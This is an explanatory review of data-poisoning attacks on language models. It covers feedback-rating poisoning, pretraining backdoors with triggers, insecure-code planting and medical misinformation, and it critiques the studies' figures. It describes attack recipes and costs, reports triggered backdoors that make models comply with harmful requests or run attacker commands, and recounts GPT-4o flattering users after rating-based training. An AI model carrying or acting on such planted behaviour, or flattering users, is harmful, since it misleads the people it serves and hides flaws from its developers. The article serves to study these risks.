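# False facts, insecure code and socially consequential output as aims of LLM data poisoning

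## Data poisoning and the three kinds of harm

Data poisoning means putting chosen material into a language model's training data, or into the ratings developers use to train it, to change how the model later behaves. The material can be a web page, a worked example or a series of thumbs-up ratings. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn what to state and do from patterns in their training data and have no separate list of checked facts. Training turns these patterns into billions of numerical weights, so anyone who can alter the data has some influence over the weights.

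*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes one method that serves three of the many aims an attacker may have. Rating a model's answers up or down made it favour false facts, insecure code and false financial news. *Knowledge injection* makes a model state a false or invented fact. *Code-pattern modification* makes a model write code with an exploitable flaw where a safe version would do. *Socially consequential output* covers false financial news, propaganda and other poisoned text whose harm comes from how many people act on it.

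### How a model learns, and who can reach the data

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers gather text, mostly from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that followed in the text slightly more probable. It repeats this step across billions or trillions of tokens, treating true and false sentences the same way.

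Outsiders can poison pretraining data without breaking into anything. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that anyone can edit a Wikipedia article or post on Reddit, and that pretraining datasets are too large for people to check document by document. They cite an earlier estimate by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the periodic snapshots that end up in training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open model, so tampering with Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of that dataset. Attackers can also try to plant comments on web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that each attempt has a 0.13% chance of putting a poisoned document into the final training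 corpus.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or agent, usually in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce good answers to prompts. These datasets are far smaller than a pretraining corpus. For instance, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pretrained its models on 100 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on about 144,000 examples. Companies often check fine-tuning data by hand, which makes it harder to poison. But they also gather it from outside contractors, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, though there is less research on how practical that would be.

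Preference tuning trains a model on judgments of which answers are better. One common method, direct preference optimization, takes two answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Another, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, needs only a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer. Both compare the model with a reference copy of itself, so training rewards a change in relative probability, not just a high probability. The judgments come from paid annotators and, at some companies, from ordinary users, which lets the public influence a part of training that is otherwise fairly closed. Users can choose the prompt and rate the model's answers, but they can't write the answers that enter the training set. Hillel and colleagues designed their attack to work within those limits.

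Many recent training recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model has solved a task, such as a command-line exercise, and training reinforces the successful attempts. All of these later stages are obstacles for someone who plants material on the web, because the poisoned behaviour has to survive training on clean data that the attacker never sees.

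### Triggers, backdoors and rates

An invented example shows how researchers describe an attack. A company fine-tunes a model on 10,000 examples, 50 of which an attacker supplied. The *poison rate*, the share of training data that is poisoned, is 0.5%. Each of those 50 contains a question about a certain bank that includes the words "amber ferry" and an answer that gives a false founding date. After training, a tester asks 200 new questions about the bank that include those words, and the model gives the false date 150 times. The *attack success rate*, the share of test prompts on which the model gives the output the attacker wanted, is 75%. When the tester leaves the words out, the model gives the false date in 2 of 200 answers. The words "amber ferry" are a *trigger*, and the false date is a *backdoor*, a poisoned behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present.

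If the company adds 90,000 clean examples before training, the poison rate drops to 0.05%, but there are still 50 poisoned examples. The added data weakens the attack if its strength depends on the rate rather than the count, and which of the two matters is one of the more important questions in the field.

Both rates depend on how they are counted. A poison rate can count documents, examples or tokens, and these give different results when poisoned documents are unusually long or short. An attack success rate depends even more on the tester's method. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, define it as the average of a score between 0 and 1, with criteria set by the attacker. Hu and colleagues report a rate of 50.9% for a set of backdoored models when every attempt counts separately, and 92.7% for the same models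 when one success in 32 attempts is enough. The test format also matters, because a model can fail a forced-choice test, where it picks between a true and a poisoned answer, but pass an open-ended test, where it writes its own. The rate also means little without a baseline from unpoisoned models, since they make mistakes too.

Some attacks have no trigger. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) uses misinformation collected from Facebook as the poison, and the false relationship it contains can shape any answer on the topic. Such an attack reaches every user who raises the topic, but it is also easier to discover than a backdoor, because a tester who asks about the topic will see the effect. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor entirely, but the backdoor does nothing until someone, or something in the model's surroundings, supplies the trigger.

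### Poisoning, retrieval and prompt injection

A chatbot can repeat a falsehood even if no one has tampered with its training data. Many assistants use retrieval, which means they look up documents when a user asks a question and base the answer on what they find. If one of those documents is false, the answer may be false too, but the model's weights don't change, and removing the document ends its influence on later answers. A poisoned model can repeat the claim without retrieving any document, and deleting the original source does not undo the training.

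Prompt injection also does not change the model's weights. An attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The effect lasts as long as the text remains in the model's input.

Security practitioners do not always agree on what counts as data poisoning. The software-security organisation OWASP publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. One entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, covers tampering with pretraining data, fine-tuning data and embeddings, the numerical form in which many retrieval systems store documents. The list has separate entries for prompt injection, weaknesses in retrieval systems and misinformation in general, but the poisoning entry also includes prompt injection among its example scenarios. The narrower definition, which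 requires poisoning to change what the model learned, is more useful for judging evidence because it separates lasting changes from temporary ones.

The techniques can still work together. Zhang and colleagues describe a website owner who places a trigger on a page so that a model backdoored through poisoned training data produces nonsense whenever it retrieves that page.

Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from *model poisoning*, in which the attacker controls the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model. That attacker has much more power than someone who can only contribute data, so success rates in one setting are a poor guide to those in the other.

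### Three categories that overlap

The three-way division comes from the abstract of *LLM Hypnosis*, which reports that the attack injected new factual claims, biased code toward insecure practices and implanted plausible but false financial news. Hillel and colleagues offer these as demonstrations of how far the attack reaches, not as a finished taxonomy.

The three categories use different criteria, so a single output can fit two or all three. Knowledge injection is defined by the output's content, a false claim. Code-pattern modification is defined by its medium, program code, and socially consequential output by its effects when people read it and act on it. For example, a false story that a central bank has cut interest rates is a false fact, and it is also a consequential output if enough traders believe it. Likewise, an assistant that writes a fraudulent web address into a payment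 program has produced dangerous code by getting a fact wrong.

False news and knowledge injection already overlap in the original study. The abstract refers to factual claims about both fictional and real-world contexts, and the latter surely include a false headline about the stock market. Hillel and colleagues also describe their financial-news experiment as changing what the model knows about real events. Their results suggest the same overlap, since invented facts and false news were both hard to plant in open-ended tests, while insecure code was not. In terms of what the model learns, false news may be a form of knowledge injection with higher stakes.

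The division is still worth keeping because the three kinds of harm require different evidence. One can check a false claim against a reliable source. Insecure code may pass every functional test, so finding the flaw takes a security review. The damage from a false news story depends on how many people see it, whether they believe it and what they do next, so it can't be measured by inspecting the story.

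### Other ways to sort attacks

Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on poisoning and found that researchers used the same words for different things. "Stealthiness", for example, sometimes meant that poisoned data was hard to spot and sometimes that the attacker needed very little of it. To address this, they propose describing each attack by four choices. The *poison set* is the data the attacker selects, such as every example that mentions a certain name. The *trigger* is the change that activates the attack, and the *poison behaviour* is the change in output that the attacker wants. *Deployment* covers whether the attacker supplies data or a finished model, and whether the attack needs a trigger at all. Each of the first three can be concrete, like a fixed word, or involve a concept, like a writing style or a political leaning. Separate measurements cover how well the attack works,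 including whether the model still performs normally on clean inputs and whether the behaviour persists through further training.

Zhang and colleagues sort attacks by goal instead. A *denial-of-service* attack makes the model produce gibberish. *Prompt extraction* makes it repeat private text from its instructions or context, and a *jailbreak* makes it comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. *Belief manipulation* makes it prefer one product over another or get a factual comparison wrong. In their experiments, all of these attacks except belief manipulation use a trigger.

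Applying the three schemes to the same examples shows where each has gaps.

| Poisoned behaviour | Kind of harm | Poison set and trigger | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers that California is larger than Texas | Knowledge injection | Questions comparing the two states; no trigger | Belief manipulation |
| The model reports an interest-rate cut that never happened | Knowledge injection and socially consequential output | Questions about interest rates; trigger optional | Belief manipulation |
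| The model leaves a security check out of code that contacts a bank | Code-pattern modification | Requests for such code; trigger optional | No matching goal |
| The model writes gibberish after a set phrase | None of the three | Any request; the phrase is the trigger | Denial of service |

The scheme from Fendley and colleagues can describe every row, but it doesn't show how serious an attack is, so a joke and a market panic could have identical entries. Sorting by goal captures the attacker's intentions well but has no category for insecure code. The three kinds of harm leave out gibberish, which matters because one of the best-known numbers in poisoning research comes from attacks that produce it.

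### The 250-document result

Earlier studies of pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data. On that assumption, large models look fairly safe, because they train on more text and an attacker would need more poison to reach the same percentage. For example, 0.1% of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens. Souly and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage.

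They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions and trained every combination three times, producing 72 models.

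The simple backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. To detect gibberish, the team measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and treated a rise of 50 as a sign of noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a successful attack. The 250 documents contained roughly 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack worked about as well at a poison rate more than twenty times lower.

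Souly and colleagues then tested two other behaviours and again found that the number of poisoned samples mattered far more than their share of the training data. In one experiment, they resumed training a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poison rates ran from 0.1% to 5%, but runs that had seen the same number of poisoned samples reached similar success rates. In the other, they fine-tuned finished chat models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

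If an attempted comment has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training corpus, an attacker would need to try commenting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which automated commenting tools could handle. The number of pages needed does not grow in proportion to the size of the training corpus.

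A near-constant count of poisoned examples describes some attacks well over some range, but the rule has exceptions and would be risky to treat as a law. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments showing that clean data can help poisoned data take effect. One small model showed none of the planted behaviour after training on 15,000 poisoned examples alone, but showed it 92% of the time, in a single run, after training on 2,500 poisoned examples mixed with 97,500 clean ones. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once the average batch (the group of examples processed in one training step) held less than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the effect held up even among 400,000 clean examples.

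The figure of 250 documents does not necessarily apply to other behaviours either. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a narrow set of backdoors and that more complex behaviours might need more data. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training, although additional clean pretraining gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a backdoor that produces gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

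Later evidence supports this caution. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command. With 250 poisoned documents, its success rate after post-training was 0.0% in all five configurations they tested, which used models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They ran each configuration only once, and their agents went through a full post-training pipeline that the gibberish models did not, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the harder behaviour and how much from the extra training. Zhang and colleagues held the poison rate at 0.1% and still saw large differences between goals. After post-training, up to 100% of triggered prompts still produced gibberish, whereas the jailbreak failed even before safety training began.

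There is a more specific reason to expect a difference for false facts. An invented trigger phrase appears almost nowhere in clean text, so little in the clean data contradicts what the poisoned documents teach. A false claim about a well-known subject competes with all the true statements about it in the corpus, and larger corpora contain more of them. A claim about something the attacker has made up faces much less competition. The number of documents needed to plant a falsehood may therefore depend on how much text about the subject the model has already been trained on, which an experiment with gibberish cannot measure.

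## Poisoning a model through user ratings

Hillel and colleagues at MIT and IBM Research released *LLM Hypnosis* in July 2025. They tried to induce false facts, insecure code and socially consequential output with the same attack, which needs only prompts and ratings. Their results therefore allow a comparison of the three harms that separate studies do not.

An attacker who can rate a model's answers but not write them can only reinforce a false statement if the model produces it. The experiments by Hillel and colleagues used an invented animal called a wag, and if the model never describes a wag as an animal, a thumbs up can't encourage it to. They therefore asked the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one. The simulated user rates the false answer up when it appears and the true answer down. The log then contains a false statement that the model produced and a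 user approved.

The attacker can also add an ordinary question to the prompt, such as "What is a wag?", so that training links the false answer to that question. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would give the false answer half the time, and in the team's tests GPT-5 gave it about that often. For the training experiments, the team built datasets that imitate the logs such an attacker would leave.

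### How a thumbs up changes the model

Most of the experiments used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it because companies can collect a thumbs up or down more cheaply than a comparison between two answers. Like other training methods, KTO works by reducing a number called the loss. For an answer with a thumbs up, the loss is

λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

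and for an answer with a thumbs down, it is

λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

The terms have the following meanings:

- r compares the model with the reference copy. It is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the model divided by its probability under the copy, so it is positive if training has made the answer more likely.
- z₀ is the average of r over all the answers the model might give, which measures how far the model has drifted overall. Subtracting it means that a liked answer has to gain more than answers in general. In practice, KTO estimates z₀ by matching prompts with answers to other prompts.
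- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 at zero and flattens out at both ends.
- β sets how quickly the curve flattens. Hillel and colleagues used 0.1, a common default.
- λ_D and λ_U are the weights for thumbs up and thumbs down. Hillel and colleagues set both to 1.

Suppose training doubles the probability of a liked answer while z₀ stays at zero. Then r is about 0.69, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.483. One rating therefore has little effect, but an attacker can submit hundreds that all favor the same behavior.

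The strength of each push depends on the slope of the S-curve, which is steepest when r equals z₀, and on how much room there is to make the answer more likely. Hillel and colleagues use the slope to explain their attack, arguing that it works best on prompts where r is near zero. But when training starts, the model and its reference copy are identical, so r is zero for every answer to every prompt, and the slope can't be what favours an answer that the model gives half the time.

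In a simplified case, a model has only two possible answers and gives the poisoned one with probability p. Training on a thumbs up for the poisoned answer raises its log-odds by an amount proportional to 1 − p, which is close to zero if the model nearly always gives that answer already. But the attacker can only rate the poisoned answer when it appears, which happens in a fraction p of attempts, so the average increase per attempt is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so each attempt is about 25 times as effective at an even split. Rating the true answer down when it appears adds another p(1 − p), which leaves the peak at 50%.

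Efficiency here means the effect per attempt. If the attacker could wait indefinitely for a rare answer, each rating of it would have a larger effect than a rating of a common one. Asking the model for a random choice is efficient because it makes an otherwise rare answer common but not certain.

KTO has some built-in protection against bad ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example stops influencing training as r moves very far from z₀ in either direction, provided the model's gradients stay bounded. They suggest that KTO therefore ignores many mislabelled examples, since a "liked" answer that the model has come to consider very unlikely may be a mistake. This does not help much against poisoned ratings, because they start at r = 0 like all the others, where the curve is steepest.

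The weights could even help an attacker, because Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend adjusting them when one kind of rating is scarce. With one thumbs up for every ten thumbs down, each thumbs up, including a malicious one, would get 10 to 15 times the weight of a thumbs down.

### Results when the model picks an answer

The standard experiment started with Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. The team trained it on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers that stood in for ordinary users' ratings. Training took less than an hour on one high-end chip. The team also checked results on a second model, Qwen 2.5-7B.

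In forced-choice tests before the attack, the model chose the false description of a wag over a healthy answer 5% of the time. After the attack, it did so 51% of the time in one form of the attack and 65% in the other. The two forms differed in whether the attacker added an ordinary question to the prompt. As an upper limit, the team also put questions and false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do, and the model then chose the false description 97% of the time.

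The false financial news consisted of four invented headlines, including ones about an emergency interest-rate rise and a sudden fall in the S&P 500. Before the attack, the model chose the false version 34% of the time, and the attack raised this to about 81%.

The insecure-code attack targeted certificate checking. A program opening an encrypted connection normally checks a certificate that proves the other computer's identity. A program that skips this check still works, but someone who intercepts the connection can read or change the traffic. The code in the experiment contacts a cryptocurrency exchange, where such tampering could cost money. After the attack, the model chose the unsafe version 53% of the time.

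A model that guesses between two options will choose the false one half the time, so 51% on the wag means that the model had become indifferent between the false description and the healthy one. That is a large change from 5%, but it falls short of a settled belief. The 53% on the code test is more impressive because that test had three options. A forced-choice test can also overstate learning. One sample question in the paper's appendix offers a false statement about the wag and the same statement with "not" inserted, so a model could choose the false one just by favouring positive statements.

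Training on the false answers barely changed the model's general ability. On TinyMMLU, a shortened exam covering many school and university subjects, the model scored 63.2% before training and 62.9% after training on data in which the team had placed the false answers directly. A company that relied on general benchmarks would not have noticed the poisoning.

The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, may have made the model easier to change. The paper's appendix gives it as 0.0001, which Hillel and colleagues describe as common for their training method, which adjusts a small set of added weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.000005 for KTO, including with this method, and found that performance depended more on the learning rate than on any other setting. A company using that rate, one-twentieth as high, might see a weaker effect from the same 200 examples.

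### Results when the model writes its own answer

Users rarely give a chatbot two statements to choose from, so open-ended tests are closer to ordinary use. When Hillel and colleagues ran these tests, the results differed across the three harms.

| Target | Forced-choice test | Open-ended test |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | From 5% to 51% or 65% | Close to the model's earlier answers at ordinary volumes; 16% with 5,000 poisoned examples in 10,000 |
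| False financial news | From 34% to about 81% | Close to the model's earlier answers at ordinary volumes |
| Disabled certificate checking | 53% | 60% |

Insecure code appeared in 60% of answers, but the invented facts and false headlines mostly disappeared. The model returned to the answers it would have given before the attack. Getting the invented animal into even 16% of answers took 5,000 poisoned examples, which was 25 times as many as in the standard experiment and half of the training data. The abstract lists the three harms together without mentioning this difference.

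GPT-4o graded the open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues first reviewed 80% of its decisions in a preliminary set of 500 to 1,000 answers and used the errors they found to improve its instructions. In the final evaluation, they checked 20 answers from each of the larger key experiments and agreed with every decision. Twenty checks without an error are still consistent with an error rate of up to about 14%, which would matter for a result of 16% but hardly for one of 60%.

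Hillel and colleagues explain the gap by what the model already knows. Zephyr has seen plenty of code that skips certificate checks, so the attack only has to make that pattern more common in its output. A false fact has to override existing knowledge or supply knowledge the model lacks. Even the wag was not entirely new to the model, because the unpoisoned answers in the training data describe Wag as a dog-walking app.

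This explanation is plausible but incomplete. When the team put false answers directly into the training data, only 200 poisoned examples were enough to make the model state the invented fact in 93% of open-ended answers. Preference tuning can therefore teach a model a new fact, but what the model learns from prompts that offer a choice doesn't seem to carry over to plain questions.

The reason may be that training affects some words much more than others. When a prompt supplies both sentences, the model chooses only at the point where they diverge and copies the rest with near certainty. By the same arithmetic as before, training has little effect on words that are already almost certain. A thumbs up would then mostly teach the model which kind of statement to pick, which is what a forced-choice test measures. In the code experiment, the prompt names the unsafe setting but the model writes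 the program itself, so choosing that setting is nearly the same as producing the harmful behaviour. When the false answer is placed directly in the data, the model has nothing to copy, and training affects every word of the answer.

This is an inference from the loss function, and measuring which words became more likely during training could test it. The open-ended and forced-choice runs also used different training settings, which may explain some of the gap.

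### Training on pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers instead of single ratings. If r_w belongs to the preferred answer and r_l to the rejected one, the loss is

−log σ(β(r_w − r_l))

An ordinary rating covers only one answer, so an attacker would need a product that shows two answers side by side, or a company that combines ratings from repeated attempts. A random choice is still useful because, in the simplified model with two answers, the chance of seeing both in two attempts is 2p(1 − p), which again peaks when each appears half the time.

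Hillel and colleagues report that the attack has comparable effects under DPO, and conclude that the weakness does not depend on the loss function. But their figures for DPO are 11% and 5%, and neither is close to the 60% for insecure code or to any of the forced-choice results under KTO. The 5% is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because the untouched model picked the false description of the wag 5% of the time. At most, these figures suggest that DPO does not block the attack completely.

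The mathematics gives some reason to expect DPO to be easier to poison than KTO. Suppose the model has come to disagree strongly with a rating, so that the number inside σ is −3. Under KTO, the push falls to less than a fifth of its maximum, whereas under DPO it is nearly twice as strong as at the start of training, because DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the model gets most wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues accordingly expect DPO to do better on clean data and KTO on noisy data. The low figures may therefore have more to do with the settings of these runs than with the method. A fair comparison is also difficult to set up, because Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best learning rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best one for DPO.

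The paper is also inconsistent about the scope of its experiments. One version of its limitations section describes an analysis of KTO alone, on one model, with two factual prompts, four headlines and a single code test. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claims about DPO and a second model, and it is a narrow basis for conclusions about preference tuning in general.

### Dilution by other users

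In the standard experiment, the attacker supplied a tenth of all ratings. A popular chatbot collects far more ratings than one person could submit, and companies have generally assumed that honest users will outweigh a malicious one. Hillel and colleagues tested this assumption with false financial news. With one poisoned example for every 100 ordinary ones, the success rate was still 73%, compared with a baseline of 34%.

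How much this proves depends on the number of poisoned examples, which differs between versions of the paper. A ratio of 1 to 100 could mean 20 poisoned examples among 2,000 ordinary ones or 200 among 20,000. In the first case, one person could do the work in an afternoon, and the attack would be very efficient. In the second, the attacker would have done as much work as in the standard experiment, and the result would mainly show that extra clean data offers little protection. That would resemble the finding that about 250 documents are enough to create a gibberish backdoor in pretraining across a wide range of dataset sizes. The versions also give different data mixes for the code experiment, so its 53% result is better evidence that the attack works than of how many ratings it needs.

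At the batch size in the appendix and a ratio of 1 to 100, about seven in ten training steps would contain no poisoned example. The attack still worked, at least when the model only had to pick an answer. In *Homeopathic Learning*, by contrast, a small set of poisoned examples became less effective once the average batch contained fewer than one of them.

Ratings on other topics dilute the poisoned ratings but don't contradict them. UltraFeedback is a general dataset, and few real users would rate answers about wags. If the subject were well known, honest users would rate the false answer down. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that when people disagree about two answers to the same prompt, KTO with equal weights moves the model towards the majority's choice. The attack should therefore work best on obscure questions, where the attacker may be the only person rating the answers.

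### How companies use ratings

Large companies often use ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) examines an attacker who flips existing preference labels, and notes that such labels affect the trained model less directly and less predictably than numerical rewards do.

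The extra step does not necessarily remove bad ratings. According to *CleanRM* (2026), reward models trained on noisy feedback memorise the noise and give biased scores, and the bias then carries over into the chatbot. In its examples, chatbots trained with conventional reward models complied with harmful requests that a chatbot trained with a cleaned-up reward model refused. The examples are selected and involve noise rather than a coordinated attack.

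Reinforcement learning creates an obstacle to planting false facts because it can only reinforce answers the chatbot already gives. The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, and training reinforces the ones that score highest. If an attacker wants it to say that a wag is an animal, but it never says so when asked a plain question, training has nothing to reinforce. Insecure code is also easier to plant in this respect, since models sometimes write it without any encouragement.

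The best-known case of user ratings going wrong did not involve an attacker. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, alongside changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

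OpenAI's automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users gave good results and did not reveal the model's sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and it released the model. It changed the model's instructions on the Sunday after the release, then restored the previous version in a rollback that began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

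This episode confirms two assumptions behind *LLM Hypnosis*: that a leading company trained on public ratings, and that an unwanted effect of this training could reach users. It does not show that one person could have caused the effect. The flattery arose from the combined preferences of many people. It was a broad change that the company noticed within days, whereas a false answer about one obscure subject would be much harder to notice.

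In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose reaction appears in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried training on several kinds of user reaction and concluded that ratings were too easy to exploit as a direct target for reinforcement learning. For instance, users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, so a model trained to predict ratings learned to give high scores to flattery and goodbyes. It also scored long answers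 above useful clarifying questions.

Meta therefore gave user ratings a smaller role. The main reward came from trained annotators' judgments. A model that predicts thumbs up only helped rank new candidate answers, and the best of these went into the next round of fine-tuning. For a malicious rating to succeed in such a system, it would first have to change the predictions. The chatbot would then have to write the false answer again on its own, and that answer would have to outrank the alternatives.

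Meta's method of selecting conversations may also hinder an attacker, although Nie and colleagues designed it for other purposes. After filtering for privacy and safety, the system removes very similar prompts, which would probably eliminate most of a few hundred near-identical attack prompts. It also limits each character to 3% of the conversations, which stops one character from dominating the data but is still about three times the share of poison in the dilution experiment.

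Some of Meta's data went to three annotators instead of one. Three independent reviewers who knew the subject would be unlikely to all approve a poisoned answer. But Nie and colleagues found that training on single, conflicting judgments worked about as well for making conversations engaging, so a company has little commercial reason to pay for three. They warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

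Even a system that ignored ratings would learn from what users type. In one experiment, Meta hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward their use. The chatbot's average use of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per answer over 120 training steps, because it was imitating the earlier conversations in its training prompts. Meta now cleans those prompts as well.

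## False claims planted in pretraining data

Ratings turned out to be a poor way to plant false facts, partly because the attacker has to get the model to write the falsehood first. Someone who publishes text on the web can write the falsehood themselves, and if the text reaches the pretraining data, the model learns from every word. The threat depends on how much false text it takes to change a model's answers and how much of it an outsider can get into the data. Separate studies have examined these two questions, and their combined results are less alarming than those of either study alone.

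### A small dose of medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public dataset for training language models. The Pile combines ordinary web pages with more carefully controlled sources, such as PubMed's medical research. The team replaced some of the training text with false medical articles written by GPT-3.5, trained models from scratch on the altered data and compared them with models trained on clean data. The experiment measures the effect of a given amount of false text, but not how hard it would be to get that text into a training set, because the team didn't have to post the articles online or get them past a filter.

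The first experiments in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* used large amounts of false text. According to the technology news site TechSpot, the researchers chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The paper's supplement describes 5,000 false articles per targeted topic and 50,000 per field, so half of the topics were targets. The other half served as controls. The researchers trained one clean and six poisoned models with 1.3 billion parameters, each on 31.4 billion tokens. False articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training tokens. These models produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and, according to TechSpot, more harmful content about other medical subjects.

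The team then reduced the share of misinformation in the training data, using vaccines as the subject. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", a result the journalist Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The model had 4 billion parameters and trained in 100,000 steps of about a million tokens each, so one false article appeared every 50 steps on average.

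The researchers poisoned only small models that they had trained themselves and that had not gone through post-training. A summary by NYU Langone, their own institution, gives the false impression that they poisoned popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

Alber and colleagues gave each model a short phrase to continue, such as the name of a vaccine followed by the word "safety", and required at least 30 tokens of new text. Reviewers then read hundreds of passages from clean and poisoned models and judged whether each was potentially harmful. Half of the ten vaccine prompts steered the model towards risks, side effects or dangers, where vaccine misinformation fits most naturally. The clean model received the same prompts, so the comparison is fair, but the increase in harmful output from poisoning might be smaller for a typical question about vaccines. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in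 Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, calls the prompts adversarial, which is too strong because none of them contained a false claim or was written to trick the model.

### What the 4.8% means

A "4.8 percent increase" could mean that the share of harmful passages rose by 4.8 percentage points, for example from 10% to 14.8%, or that it rose by 4.8% in relative terms, from 10% to about 10.5%. It almost certainly means percentage points, because the sample was too small to detect a relative increase of that size.

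In a summary for doctors, Carew gives the result's p-value as 0.038, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the poison had no effect. If the clean model produced harmful text 10% of the time, a rise of 4.8 percentage points would reach that p-value with roughly 300 to 400 passages from each model, which fits the hundreds that the reviewers read. A relative rise of 4.8% would require more than 20,000 passages from each model.

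TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same dose. The article presents this as a share of all answers rather than an increase over the clean model, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

An increase of almost five points is worrying for a medical tool, but the evidence for it is thin. The p-value is only just below the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the team had tried several doses to find the smallest with a significant effect. The test also compares individual models only by counting passages, so it can't separate the effect of the poison from ordinary variation between models. Two models trained on clean data in different random orders would probably differ a little in how often they produce harmful text. The results at larger doses leave little doubt that false articles can make a model less safe, but the 0.001% threshold is much less certain.

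It is also unclear how many poisoned articles a larger model would require. TechSpot quotes the team's estimate that a similar attack on the largest LLaMA 2 model, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This assumes that the attacker must keep the poison rate at 0.001%. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, as in the experiments where 250 documents planted a gibberish backdoor, 2,000 articles might still be enough.

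False claims have to compete with other text on the same subject, so for them the truth probably lies somewhere in between. False articles about vaccines that make up 0.001% of all tokens are a much larger share of the text about vaccines. If vaccines accounted for 0.1% of The Pile, the false articles would make up about 1% of that text. The same number of articles about a rarely mentioned drug would be a far larger share of the text about that drug. Alber and colleagues found that some medication names were among the rarest of the medical terms they counted in The Pile, while terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common.

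### Why medical exams missed the poison

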